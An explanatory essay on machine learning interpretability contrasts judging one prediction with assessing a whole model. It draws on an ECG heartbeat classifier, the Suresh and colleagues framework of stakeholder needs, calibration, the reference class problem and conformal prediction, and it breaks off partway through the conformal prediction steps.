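# Judging one prediction or judging the whole model: two evaluation tasks in machine learning interpretability

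## Two questions a person can ask of a predictive model

Machine learning interpretability studies how to make the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. Two of its most common aims are easy to confuse. The single-prediction check is judging whether a person can rely on one given output of a model, and the whole-model assessment is finding out what a model does well and badly across the cases it will be used on. They require different evidence, and a good answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

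For example, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, into four types. A beat may be normal, supraventricular ectopic (an out-of-place beat that starts above the heart's lower chambers), ventricular ectopic (one that starts in the lower chambers) or fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat). The last three are rhythm problems.

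Suppose a program has labelled one odd-looking beat in a patient's heart trace as supraventricular ectopic. The physician can accept the label, overrule it, order further tests or ask a colleague. To decide, the physician needs to know whether the label is right for this beat, or at least likely enough to be right to act on. The trace might lack a P wave, the small bump ahead of the main spike, whose absence is one sign of a supraventricular beat. Earlier beats of nearly the same shape may have had the same diagnosis. Evidence may also come from outside the program. Physicians normally look at a strip of beats recorded from several positions on the body, whereas the program receives one beat in isolation. The physicians who labelled its examples could also see the neighbouring beats, so some beats that look alike carry different labels for reasons the program has no access to. If the physician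 can't tell whether the label is right, the check is still useful because it shows that another test is needed.

A committee decides whether the hospital should adopt the program, on which wards, and with how much supervision. Its members have no particular patient in mind and want to know how often the program will be wrong on the hospital's patients, which types of beat it confuses, whether it does worse for some patients than for others, and how much harm its mistakes would do. They need error rates measured on patients like the hospital's own and an account of the program's known weak spots, and examining a single beat, however carefully, adds very little to either.

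### The basic vocabulary

A *model* is a function that a computer has fitted to examples so that it can handle new ones. The heartbeat model's *input* is a recorded beat of at most 1.5 seconds, measured 125 times a second, which gives fewer than 190 numbers. Its *prediction* is its output, here the type of beat, not a forecast. Suresh and colleagues took the model's design from a neural network that Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh described in *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (2018). They fitted it to 81,123 beats with known labels, the *training data*, and held back another 20,284, the *test data*, to measure its performance on beats not used in the fitting. *Accuracy* is the share of test predictions that match the label. The heartbeat model's accuracy was 98.3%, but it varied widely between types of beat. A *slice* is a subset of cases that share a feature, such as fusion beats or patients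 over 80, on which performance is measured separately.

In symbols, write x for an input, f(x) for the model's prediction and y for the correct label. To carry out a single-prediction check is to ask of one x whether f(x) = y, at a moment when nobody present knows y. (If they knew it, they would not need the model.) To carry out a whole-model assessment is to ask for a family of frequencies. For each slice S that matters, somebody has to estimate

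A(S) = (number of cases in S with f(x) = y) / (number of cases in S),

where S holds cases like those the model will meet in use. Even this can hide which way the errors run. Suresh (2023), in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that recommends whether to grant loans: applicants may worry most about wrongful refusals and lenders about loans that nobody repays, so they would want different counts from the same test.

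The condition that S should resemble real use causes much of the trouble. Suresh distinguishes the people in a dataset from the people a model is used on after its release, and points out that nothing guarantees the two groups are similar. The heartbeat recordings came from 47 people, according to Kachuee and colleagues, and at least two cardiologists labelled each beat. The later study has about a hundred thousand beats, or roughly 2,000 per person. Because so many beats come from so few people, the hospital committee would have to ask how well the program works on everybody else.

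The committee would also want to know how the builders divided the data between training and testing. *Data leakage* is information present in the training and test data but missing in real use, and it can make a model look more accurate than it is. If a model is tested on heartbeats from patients whose other beats it trained on, its task is easier than it will be with new patients. *ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that many existing heartbeat models failed to avoid leakage, against the recommendations of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which sets standards for medical devices.

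Many models also give a *confidence score* with each prediction, which estimates how likely it is to be right. In the heartbeat network, the last layer produces a probability for each type of beat, and the most probable type becomes the prediction. A physician would naturally look at this score first, but it gives no reason for the prediction, as Suresh and colleagues note. People can only find out whether predictions with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten by counting over many cases.

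### The task and the explanation are different things

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system to a human in understandable terms. They thought some systems don't need it, such as software that sorts letters by postal code, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long experience has shown that the system works well enough. They thought interpretability is needed when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or fully define a fair loan decision.

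They also distinguished explanations by scope. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, such as the rejection of a particular loan application. A *global explanation* describes general patterns in how a model behaves over all or many inputs, and their example was the features that govern how galaxies form. Molnar (2025), in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, also sorts current methods by scope, and adds that applying a global method to a subset of the data makes it "regional", so scope ranges from a single case to all the data.

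*Feature attributions*, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output, are among the best-known local explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method for producing them called LIME. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME computes these scores by making many copies of the input with parts missing, recording the model's output for each copy, and fitting a simple weighted sum that matches those outputs near the original input. For a heartbeat, the scores appear as highlighted stretches of the trace.

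Ribeiro and colleagues' paper also contains an early distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably after deployment. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) includes both tasks in a wider framework of needs. Suresh and collaborators later developed two tools, one for each task.

The type of explanation often doesn't match the evaluation task, although pairing local explanations with single-prediction checks and global ones with whole-model assessments is a decent first guess. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used a local explanation to judge a whole model. Their text classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of a single post showed that the model relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either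 subject. This raised the suspicion of a wider problem, but it took a count over the training data to show its extent: "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

Facts about the whole model can help the physician just as much. A physician who knows that the program performs much worse on some types of beat than on others has reason to check its labels for those types more carefully, even before looking at an explanation. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors consistently wanted to know an AI tool's specific limitations so that they could allow for them when making decisions.

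A local explanation gives the reasons for a model's output, and it can do so faithfully even when the output is wrong, so explaining a prediction is not the same as checking it. One medical student in the heartbeat study said that LIME sometimes highlighted things the student would also have considered, but still thought the prediction was wrong. Much useful evidence, such as a confidence score, a further test on the patient, or a table of error rates by age group, is not an explanation.

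Suresh and colleagues left methods out of the list of tasks in their 2021 framework. A method is a way of carrying out a task, and how well it suits someone depends on what they know and are trying to do. For example, if physicians shown highlighted traces accept more of the correct labels and reject more of the wrong ones, the highlights help them check single predictions. A separate test is needed to show whether the same highlights would help a committee find the model's weak spots.

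### When the output is an answer, a report or a proof

A language model produces text in response to a request, so its "prediction" may be an answer to a question, a report or a finished piece of work. Both evaluation tasks still apply, but they require more care in defining what counts as one output and which cases the model will meet. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that the unit to judge may be a single response, a task or a whole conversation; settling one billing dispute, for example, can take several turns. Zhao also argues that how well a model scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, is a different question from how reliable it is in service. Two people using identical software can encounter failures at very different rates because they ask it for different things. Assessing a language model as a whole therefore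 always means assessing it for somebody's use. That seems right, although Zhao offers a research agenda for putting it into practice, with no validated method yet.

Even a single prediction can be hard to judge, because people can word the same question in many ways. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, reworded versions of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy typically moved by five percentage points or less, while up to 23% of the questions changed between right and wrong. Similarly, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that, on a school mathematics benchmark, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. If a person cannot yet tell whether an answer is correct, this instability is a reason for caution,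 though it does not prove that the answer is wrong.

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify a single output almost completely. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean is a proof assistant, which lets a computer check every step of an argument written as code. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as a remedy for a bottleneck of trust, since no mathematician can personally verify every result. Someone must still confirm that a Lean proof uses the intended assumptions and judge whether the result matters. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* leaves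 both tasks to human mathematicians. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, a reader has to go through the argument. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two.

Even a flawless proof is weak evidence of how good the model is at mathematics in general. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 groups of published results by 4,000 gives about 9%, which is not a success rate because OpenAI chose what to release and a group need not correspond to one problem. Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Mathematicians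 need that list to decide which kinds of problem to give the model, but not to use one of the theorems.

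## How the two tasks fit among the needs of people who use or face a model

Other people besides the physician and the hospital committee have an interest in the heartbeat program. Its developers want to find and fix its mistakes, a regulator wants to check that it meets the rules for medical devices, and a patient may want to know why a doctor believed it. Suresh and colleagues designed their 2021 framework to describe these *stakeholders*, meaning anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by a model. The single-prediction check and the whole-model assessment are two of the framework's five tasks.

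Earlier schemes mostly sorted people by expertise or by role, such as engineer, executive or end user, and then assigned needs to each category. Those based on expertise, for example, matched novices with teaching tools and experts with debugging tools. Suresh and colleagues thought both kinds of scheme were too coarse. Doctors and patients could both count as "consumers" of a medical model, although they know very different amounts of medicine and probably need different explanations. People in different categories can also share a need. Role schemes tend to treat examining individual predictions as developers' work, but an auditor with far less training in machine learning may want to do it too. The framework therefore describes people's knowledge separately from their needs.

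### What people know

In this scheme, formal knowledge is theory that people learn from textbooks and courses. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory, gained by practice with tools. Personal knowledge comes from people's own lives. It includes memories, tricks of the trade and values, and is hard to write down. Each type can concern machine learning, the data domain (the subject of the model's data, such as cardiology) or the *milieu* (the physical and social surroundings in which people meet the model), which gives nine combinations. For example, a cardiologist has formal knowledge of the data domain, a data scientist who works with standard software packages has instrumental knowledge of machine learning, and a loan applicant has personal knowledge of the milieu.

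The milieu is the most unusual part. Suresh and colleagues argue that a complete explanation of an automated loan decision should cover the model, its data and history such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, which helps explain why the data look the way they do. People who have lived with that history may also see an error where a developer sees none. This matters for both evaluation tasks, because somebody has to decide what counts as a wrong output before judging one prediction or counting a whole model's mistakes.

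### Goals, objectives and tasks

Needs come in three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. Suresh and colleagues don't expect any tool to deliver these directly. People approach them over time, through repeated use or, in the case of trust, through regulation. Below the goals are seven objectives:

- debug or improve the model
- ensure that it complies with standards or regulations
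- work out how to use its output in further actions
- justify those actions to others
- find out what happens to one's own data
- learn about the domain
- contest a decision

The five tasks are at the bottom, and a person can carry them out right away. The table lists the objectives the framework connects to each task and how many of the 58 surveyed papers mentioned that task.

| Task | Objectives it serves | Papers (of 58) |
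|---|---|---|
| T1: assess the reliability of a given prediction | Use an output; contest a decision | 5 |
| T2: detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | Contest a decision; use an output; comply with standards; debug | 8 |
| T3: understand the extent of the information the model is using | Justify actions; find out what happens to one's data | 6 |
| T4: understand the influence of different factors on the output | Learn about the domain; comply with standards | 11 |
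| T5: understand the model's strengths and limitations | Use an output; debug | 5 |

T1, the single-prediction check, helps people decide whether and how to act on an output, and so guards against harm and over-reliance. It also helps people contest decisions. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because its model predicts that they will default. If the applicant can show that this prediction was unreliable, they have evidence against the refusal. The applicant is doing the same task as a physician who checks a prediction before acting on it, but is doing it after the decision and probably with much less access to the model.

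T5, the whole-model assessment, also helps people use outputs, since doctors who know a tool's limitations can allow for them. It helps with debugging too. If developers learn that the heartbeat program does badly on fusion beats, they know to collect more recordings of those beats.

Suresh and colleagues connect only one objective, using an output, to both T1 and T5. A designer who knows that someone has this objective may still not know which of the two tasks to support, and the person's job title is even less helpful.

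One task can also be a means to another. In an example from the 2021 paper, someone who wants to improve a model learns its strengths and limitations by repeatedly checking the reliability of individual predictions. Suresh and colleagues don't advise on how many predictions to check or how to choose them, though both matter a good deal. A developer who looks only at typical beats may never see the kind that the program gets wrong.

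### Trying the framework on 58 papers

Suresh and colleagues tested whether the framework could describe existing work by applying it to 58 papers about interpretability systems or the people who use them. They found the papers through keyword searches, citations and the bibliographies of earlier surveys. They left out papers that introduced a new technique without discussing who would use it. At least two of them read each paper and marked the types of knowledge, goals, objectives and tasks in it. When they disagreed, they discussed the passage until they agreed.

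Every category appeared in more than one paper. Debugging and justifying actions were the most common objectives, with 21 papers each. T4 was the most common task, with 11 papers, and T1 and T5 were the least common, with five each.

These counts are small, and they measure what researchers wrote about, which may be quite different from what people need. The published figures add up to 95 mentions of an objective and 35 of a task, so at least 23 of the 58 papers mentioned none of the five tasks. Researchers seem to have found it easier to state an explanation's general purpose than to say what a person would do with it.

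The papers listed under T1 and T5 also show how easily the two tasks can be confused. Two papers appear under both, so only eight separate papers address either task. One entry under T1 concerns people who trust a model more or less after observing its accuracy, which sounds like a judgement of the whole model. One under T5 concerns knowing when to trust a prediction and when to be sceptical, which a physician might need for a single heartbeat. The interviews with doctors that illustrate T5 in the text are among the 58 papers, but not among the five listed for T5. These problems don't undermine the distinction, but they mean that a difference of a few papers between the two tasks tells us very little.

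A bigger weakness is that the people who invented the categories also did the coding. This shows that they can fit the literature into their own scheme, but not that outsiders would code the papers the same way. Settling disagreements by discussion also hides how often two readers initially disagreed. Outsiders can at least inspect the result, because Suresh and colleagues put an interactive figure online that links the codes across all 58 papers.

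Some needs, such as persuading users or getting them to adopt a system, did not fit the framework. Suresh and colleagues left persuasion out because it is something a company wants from its users, whereas the framework covers what stakeholders want for themselves. They call the framework a "living" artifact and expect to add goals, objectives and tasks as machine learning spreads. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the framework is incomplete, but it also makes the framework hard to prove wrong.

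The survey was more useful for finding gaps in the research. Only seven papers dealt with contesting a decision and six with finding out what happens to one's data, and these mostly made legal arguments that people need to do these things, without building tools to help them. Researchers had therefore done much less for the loan applicant who wants to show that a prediction was unreliable than for the physician.

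Suresh and colleagues also advise people who run user studies. To compare similar techniques, such as two ways of computing feature attributions, they suggest testing at the level of tasks, because researchers can give each technique to a different group and measure how well people do. For larger systems, which participants will use in different ways to reach the same goal, they suggest testing at the level of objectives and relying mostly on observation and conversation. Under this advice, researchers comparing two ways of highlighting heartbeats would have to choose in advance whether to ask people to judge single beats or to find the program's weak spots.

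Researchers can use the types of knowledge to decide whom to recruit for a study. If a study of a diagnostic tool can't find enough doctors, medical students may be suitable substitutes because they share the doctors' formal knowledge. A study of loan explanations needs participants whose life experience resembles that of real applicants.

### One output or the whole model

T2, T3 and T4 can each be about one output or about the whole model. Detecting discrimination may mean checking whether a bank refused one applicant because of race, or whether it refuses one group more often than another. For T3, a person may ask what information went into one inference, or which of their records the model ever uses. The eleven papers under T4 cover people who want to know which factors influenced a decision about them, and practitioners who want to know how drift in the data would change a model's outputs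 in general.

T1 and T5 differ from the other tasks because their definitions include the scope. They are arguably a single question, how far people can rely on the outputs, applied to one case and to all cases. A tidier framework would have four questions, each with two scopes. It would also make the paper counts fairer to compare, since T4 includes papers of both scopes while papers on reliability are split between T1 and T5. Reliability would still come second, with eight papers to T4's eleven.

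Ribeiro and colleagues had already divided trust by scope in 2016, separating trust in a prediction from trust in a model. They proposed supporting trust in a prediction by explaining it with LIME, and trust in a model by showing a representative set of explained predictions. They thought accuracy on held-out data was not enough to judge a whole model, partly because the accuracy measure may not reflect the product's goal. They also warned that a feature can matter a lot near one input but little across the model, or the reverse.

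These two kinds of trust correspond closely to T1 and T5, but trust is a state of mind, and people can trust a prediction that is wrong. Suresh and colleagues treated trust as a long-term goal and defined the task as assessing reliability, which can properly end in distrust. This seems like an improvement, because if the aim is trust, a tool that makes people believe every prediction looks like a success.

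Doshi-Velez and Kim offered the contrast between local and global explanations only as a hypothesis about which applications have similar explanation needs. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and identifying inappropriate posts on social media both involve a fairly quick decision about a specific case, though they seem to have little else in common. A scientist exploring a large biological dataset is looking for general patterns and may have days to find them. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected local explanations to matter when someone needs a justification for one decision, and global ones when the aim is scientific understanding or the detection of bias. Other factors they thought might matter included the time available, the user's expertise, and which part of the problem statement is incomplete and how badly.

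Doshi-Velez and Kim also described how to test such hypotheses. Researchers would fill in a large table with real applications as rows, methods as columns, and in each cell a measure of how well the method worked in that application. They could then analyze the table statistically to find which factors make applications alike. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that this would be expensive, since every cell needs an evaluation in a real setting. The survey of 58 papers can't replace the table because it records only which needs researchers mention, not how well any method meets them.

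### Whether roles predict needs

Interview evidence supports the role-based approach. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and identified three roles. Model builders design and test models. Model breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for problems and may not know much machine learning. Model consumers, such as physicians and bank staff, use the outputs. The same person can have more than one role.

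The interviews also revealed that builders examine a model through three "lenses", focusing on instances, features or models. They look at instances mainly to test the whole model, assembling cases on which it should behave as expected and looking for edge cases where it might not. They use the model lens mostly to compare several candidate models. The instance and model lenses are therefore a poor match for T1 and T5 respectively.

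Consumers' needs seem closer to the single-prediction check. One interviewee, who works on a system for lung cancer procedures, told Hong and colleagues that physicians almost always want an explanation of the prediction. Much of this evidence is second-hand, however, because 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers. They may have accurately described what consumers asked for without recognizing what they needed.

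More recent taxonomies disagree about how far a person's role determines whether they need local or global explanations. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match local and global methods to roles. They think global methods are typically valuable to developers and to validators such as auditors, while local methods better serve operators such as doctors and the people whom decisions affect. The 2021 framework was meant to replace this kind of pairing. But Dhar and colleagues also warn against relying on job titles and accept that a developer may act as a validator during an audit. Their own list of methods does not follow the pairing strictly, since it recommends gradient-based feature attributions, which are local, to developers and validators.

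Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, nearly reverse the pairing for doctors. They reviewed 37 studies of people using AI systems to make sense of data and reach decisions. Like most of the field, they connect local explanations with accepting or rejecting one recommendation. They connect global explanations with learning a system's strengths and weaknesses, for instance from a *model card*, a document that describes a model's training data, known biases and intended use. But they report that domain experts depend less on local explanations than other people do. A clinician can often choose a treatment from the patient's data, and is more interested in how the model works overall. They cite only one study for this, which is weak support for a general rule about experts but a good reason not to assume that every doctor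 wants a local explanation.

Ziadeh and Knoche also complain that studies of explainable AI describe their tasks poorly, and they think this is one reason the studies' results contradict each other. This fits the small number of tasks in the 2021 survey. If a study doesn't report whether participants were judging single recommendations or the system as a whole, readers can't tell which its results apply to.

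In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) divide explainability into six components: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and communication. By their account, most research has concentrated on output and neglected the rest. Their distinction between output and quality resembles the one between T1 and T5, but it classifies the evidence rather than the question. A physician who doubts one label, for example, may want evidence of both kinds. They also provide a bank of 112 questions that users might ask, grouped for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, with no separate group for people who want to contest a decision about themselves.

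Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, largely drop the distinction between judging one prediction and judging the whole model. They want to judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible, and they sort it by audience and type of action. One type, decisions about deployment and use, includes both a user deciding whether to trust an output and a company predicting where its model will fail. The distinction reappears in their list of what each audience needs, where end users trust or override an output, and policymakers and auditors receive summaries of the whole system.

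*GFGE* (2026) is closer to the 2021 framework. It recognises that several audiences may ask several questions about one system, and it bases the choice of method on the question, the available evidence and the consequences of a mistake. So the dispute is less about the distinction between the two tasks than about who needs which kind of answer. The evidence favours asking people what they need over inferring it from their role.

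### People mix up the tasks, and the framework leaves the method open

Users may think a tool answers a question it wasn't designed for, even if its designer knows exactly which task it is for. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people three local explanations of a model's output on whether an applicant would get a higher credit card limit, then asked them questions that the explanations could only partly answer. Participants mostly read the explanations correctly when the answer was there, but when it wasn't, they often made up a plausible one without noticing. One explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature changed, and participants judged the feature's importance by how the curve looked.

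Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation can't support a conclusion and offers an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Xuan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which users drew conclusions about the whole model from local explanations. A tool for checking single predictions will therefore probably influence what people think of the whole model, even if its designers don't intend that, so it would help if they stated what the tool can't show.

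The two tasks also overlap in how the tools that Suresh and collaborators developed for them are described. The abstract of Suresh's 2023 dissertation presents both the tool for single predictions and Kaleidoscope, the tool for whole models, as giving insight into a model's strengths and limitations, which is the wording of T5. This fits the idea that people can learn about the whole model by repeatedly checking single predictions, but it makes it harder to tell which task a tool has helped people do.

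Because the framework leaves methods out of its tasks, it doesn't specify which method designers should use. Suresh and colleagues anticipated this complaint and suggested first finding out what stakeholders know and how they tend to think, then choosing the form of the explanation. Someone who reasons from experience may do better with examples, while someone with theoretical training may prefer an account of the mechanism.

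They also want designers to consider who benefits from an explanation. Telling a refused applicant that $3,000 more income would have secured the loan leaves the bank's decision unquestioned and puts the burden of change on the applicant. Evidence that the model acted arbitrarily or discriminated would give the applicant grounds to contest the decision.

This advice is useful for fitting an explanation to a person. But someone still has to test examples, highlights and other methods on each task to find out whether they reveal that a prediction is wrong or show where a model is weak.

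## Why overall accuracy does not settle a single case, and a single case does not settle the model

Overall accuracy is usually the easiest evidence to get about a model. If the heartbeat program is right 98.3% of the time, the committee can expect 17 errors per 1,000 beats, as long as the hospital's beats resemble the test data. But the physician generally can't assume that any one label is 98.3% likely to be right, partly because of arithmetic and partly because there are limits to what anyone can learn from data about a single case.

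### The errors in 10,000 heartbeats

Suresh and colleagues published the share of each type of beat in their data and the program's accuracy on each type. The table applies those figures to 10,000 beats.

| Type of beat | Beats | Accuracy | Errors | Lowest possible share of correct labels when the program outputs this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8,930 | 99.6% | 36 | 98.5% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 270 | 70.5% | 80 | 68% |
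| Ventricular ectopic | 710 | 95.7% | 31 | 83% |
| Fusion | 80 | 70.4% | 24 | 28% |

The program makes about 170 errors (171 after rounding each row). Almost half of them, 80, are among the supraventricular beats, which make up only 2.7% of the data. The program mislabels one normal beat in 250 but about one abnormal beat in eight, and overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because most beats are normal. A program that called every beat normal would be 89.3% accurate but medically useless, because it would miss every abnormal beat.

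Accuracy by type is a big improvement for the committee, but the physician can't use it directly, because finding the right row for a beat requires knowing the beat's true type. The physician sees only the output, and so needs to know how often the program is right when it outputs "normal" or "supraventricular". That depends on which wrong labels the program gave, which accuracy by type doesn't show.

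The accuracy for each type of beat does limit how often a given label can be wrong, though. At worst, the program labelled all 134 of the misclassified abnormal beats "normal", along with 8,894 beats that really were normal. In that case 8,894 of its 9,028 "normal" labels, or 98.5%, would be correct, so the true figure is between 98.5% and 100%. The same reasoning gives 68% to 100% for "supraventricular" and 28% to 100% for "fusion". The program could therefore classify 70.4% of fusion beats correctly and still be wrong almost three times in four when it outputs "fusion".

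To narrow these ranges, the committee needs a full table of true types against outputs, preferably for its own patients, because the figures also depend on the mix of beats. Suppose the same program is used on a cardiac ward where 60% of beats are normal, 20% supraventricular, 18% ventricular and 2% fusion, and its accuracy for each type stays the same. Overall accuracy drops to 92.5%, and a "normal" output might be right only 89% of the time.

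### From an average to one input

Three error rates are involved here. Let X be the input and Y the correct label of a case drawn at random from those the model will receive. The vertical bar means "among cases where".

- Average error: E = P(f(X) ≠ Y)
- Error within a slice S: E(S) = P(f(X) ≠ Y | the case is in S)
- Error at one input x: e(x) = P(f(X) ≠ Y | X = x)

The program always gives the same output for the same x, but its error rate e(x) can still lie between 0 and 1, because beats that look alike sometimes have different correct labels. The overall error rate E is the average of e(x) over all inputs. If slices divide up all the cases, E is also the average of the slices' error rates, weighted by size.

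Different patterns of error can produce the same average. An error rate E of 1.7% fits a program with a 1.7% chance of error on every beat, but it also fits one that is always right on 98.3% of beats and always wrong on the rest. The physician could trust all of the first program's labels equally, but whether a label from the second was right would depend on the kind of beat.

The average error rate limits how common very unreliable labels can be. If a share q of beats each have at least a 50% chance of being mislabeled, they add at least 0.5q to the average, so q can't exceed 3.4%. Overall accuracy can therefore show that such labels are rare, but it can't rule out that the label on the screen is one of them.

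We cannot measure e(x) directly by counting the errors on many beats with this exact trace, because a trace of nearly 190 numbers almost never recurs.

Models that perform well on average can still disagree widely about individuals. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, studied models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They devised 594 ways to build such a model, varying the type of model, the handling of measurements and missing data, and the hospital that supplied the patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each version 100 times, each time on a different random sample, and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients from Leuven.

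With 10,000 synthetic patients in each sample, the models did well on average at telling malignant tumours from benign ones. But the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient covered an average range of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for one patient the range was 0.99. If the threshold for recommending surgery were a 10% risk, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different recommendation from the majority for a given patient. When Barreñada and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed only the random sample, the average range was 0.04. Larger samples had reduced the uncertainty from sampling, but they did little to reduce the uncertainty from modelling choices and differences between hospitals.

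Some of this spread comes from applying models trained in Rome or Malmö to patients in Leuven, which a hospital could avoid by training on its own patients. But every model used the same six predictors, so the study probably understates how much reasonable models can differ. Barreñada and colleagues still think a benefit across the population is enough to justify using a model, provided doctors treat its estimate for any one patient as highly uncertain.

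### Which group does the case belong to?

If e(x) can't be determined, the obvious substitute is the error rate for similar cases, but cases can be similar in many ways. Suppose the program outputs "supraventricular" for a beat from an 83-year-old. The physician could look up its error rate for all beats, for beats with that output, for patients over 80, or for this patient's earlier beats. The beat belongs to all four groups, and their error rates will usually differ.

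The same event can be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many people think it is a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the main rival interpretations, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, have their own versions of it.

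Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. An insurer could match Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits and use their death rate. The answer depends on which characteristics the insurer picks, and any choice ignores something else about Sam. Adding more characteristics doesn't solve this, because the group of matching people shrinks until only Sam is left, and there is no good reason to expect the death rate to stabilize as the group shrinks.

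Another of Dawid's examples is closer to the heartbeat program. To estimate the risk that Karl will fail a statistics exam, one can use his failure rate in other exams or other students' failure rate in statistics. Both seem reasonable, but they typically differ. Likewise, the program's record on this patient's other beats and its record on similar beats from other patients are both relevant, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to the information one takes into account, and that there is no objective individual risk to discover.

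Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that two models that make many predictions can't both remain equally well justified while differing a lot on many people. If the models often disagree substantially, the cases on which they disagree form a group large enough to test. Suppose one cancer model gives 1,000 patients a risk of about 30% and another gives the same patients about 10%. The first model's estimates imply about 300 cancers and the second's about 100, so counting the actual cancers will show that at least one model is wrong. If there are 200, both are wrong. The developers can then correct the models and look for the next disagreement.

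This answers the worry about model choice well if someone can collect outcomes for enough of the disputed patients. It would probably reduce disagreement among Barreñada and colleagues' models. But it corrects only averages over groups, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single person.

### Calibration describes groups of predictions

A confidence score seems to avoid the problem, since the program attaches it to this particular output. Write c(x) for the score. The program is calibrated if, for every value p that the score takes,

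P(f(X) = Y | c(X) = p) = p.

If a model is calibrated, 90% of its outputs with a score of 0.9 are right. This describes the group of cases with that score, so calibration also depends on a reference class, which the model's scores define. A single wrong output with a score of 0.99 doesn't show that the scores are badly calibrated, but ten wrong outputs in a hundred such cases would be very strong evidence that they are.

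Calibrated scores can also be uninformative. If the heartbeat program attached a score of 0.983 to every output, it would be perfectly calibrated on beats like the test data, but the physician would learn nothing about which labels to doubt. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that giving everyone in a group the same score can hide discrimination. A bank could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for that community, but the members most likely to repay would lose out because their scores would be too low.

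Dawid shows how to make the calibration requirement stricter. Suppose it rains every second day, on the odd-numbered days. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who announces 0% or 100% and is always right. Checking only the odd-numbered days distinguishes them, because it rains on all of those days and the first forecaster still announces 50%. The strictest version requires calibration on every subset of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain.

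That condition is so strong that if two forecasters with the same information both meet it, their forecasts must become practically identical in the long run. But a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still meet the condition, so it doesn't determine the right forecast for any particular day. There is also no general method for making forecasts that are sure to meet it whatever the weather does.

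### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, starts from a model's scores and adds a guarantee that holds even when the scores are poor. It replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, called the *coverage*. The most common version, *split* conformal prediction, works as follows for the heartbeat program with a coverage of 90%.

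1. Set aside some labelled beats that played no part in training. These are the calibration set. Real ones are much larger, but nine beats are enough to show the method.
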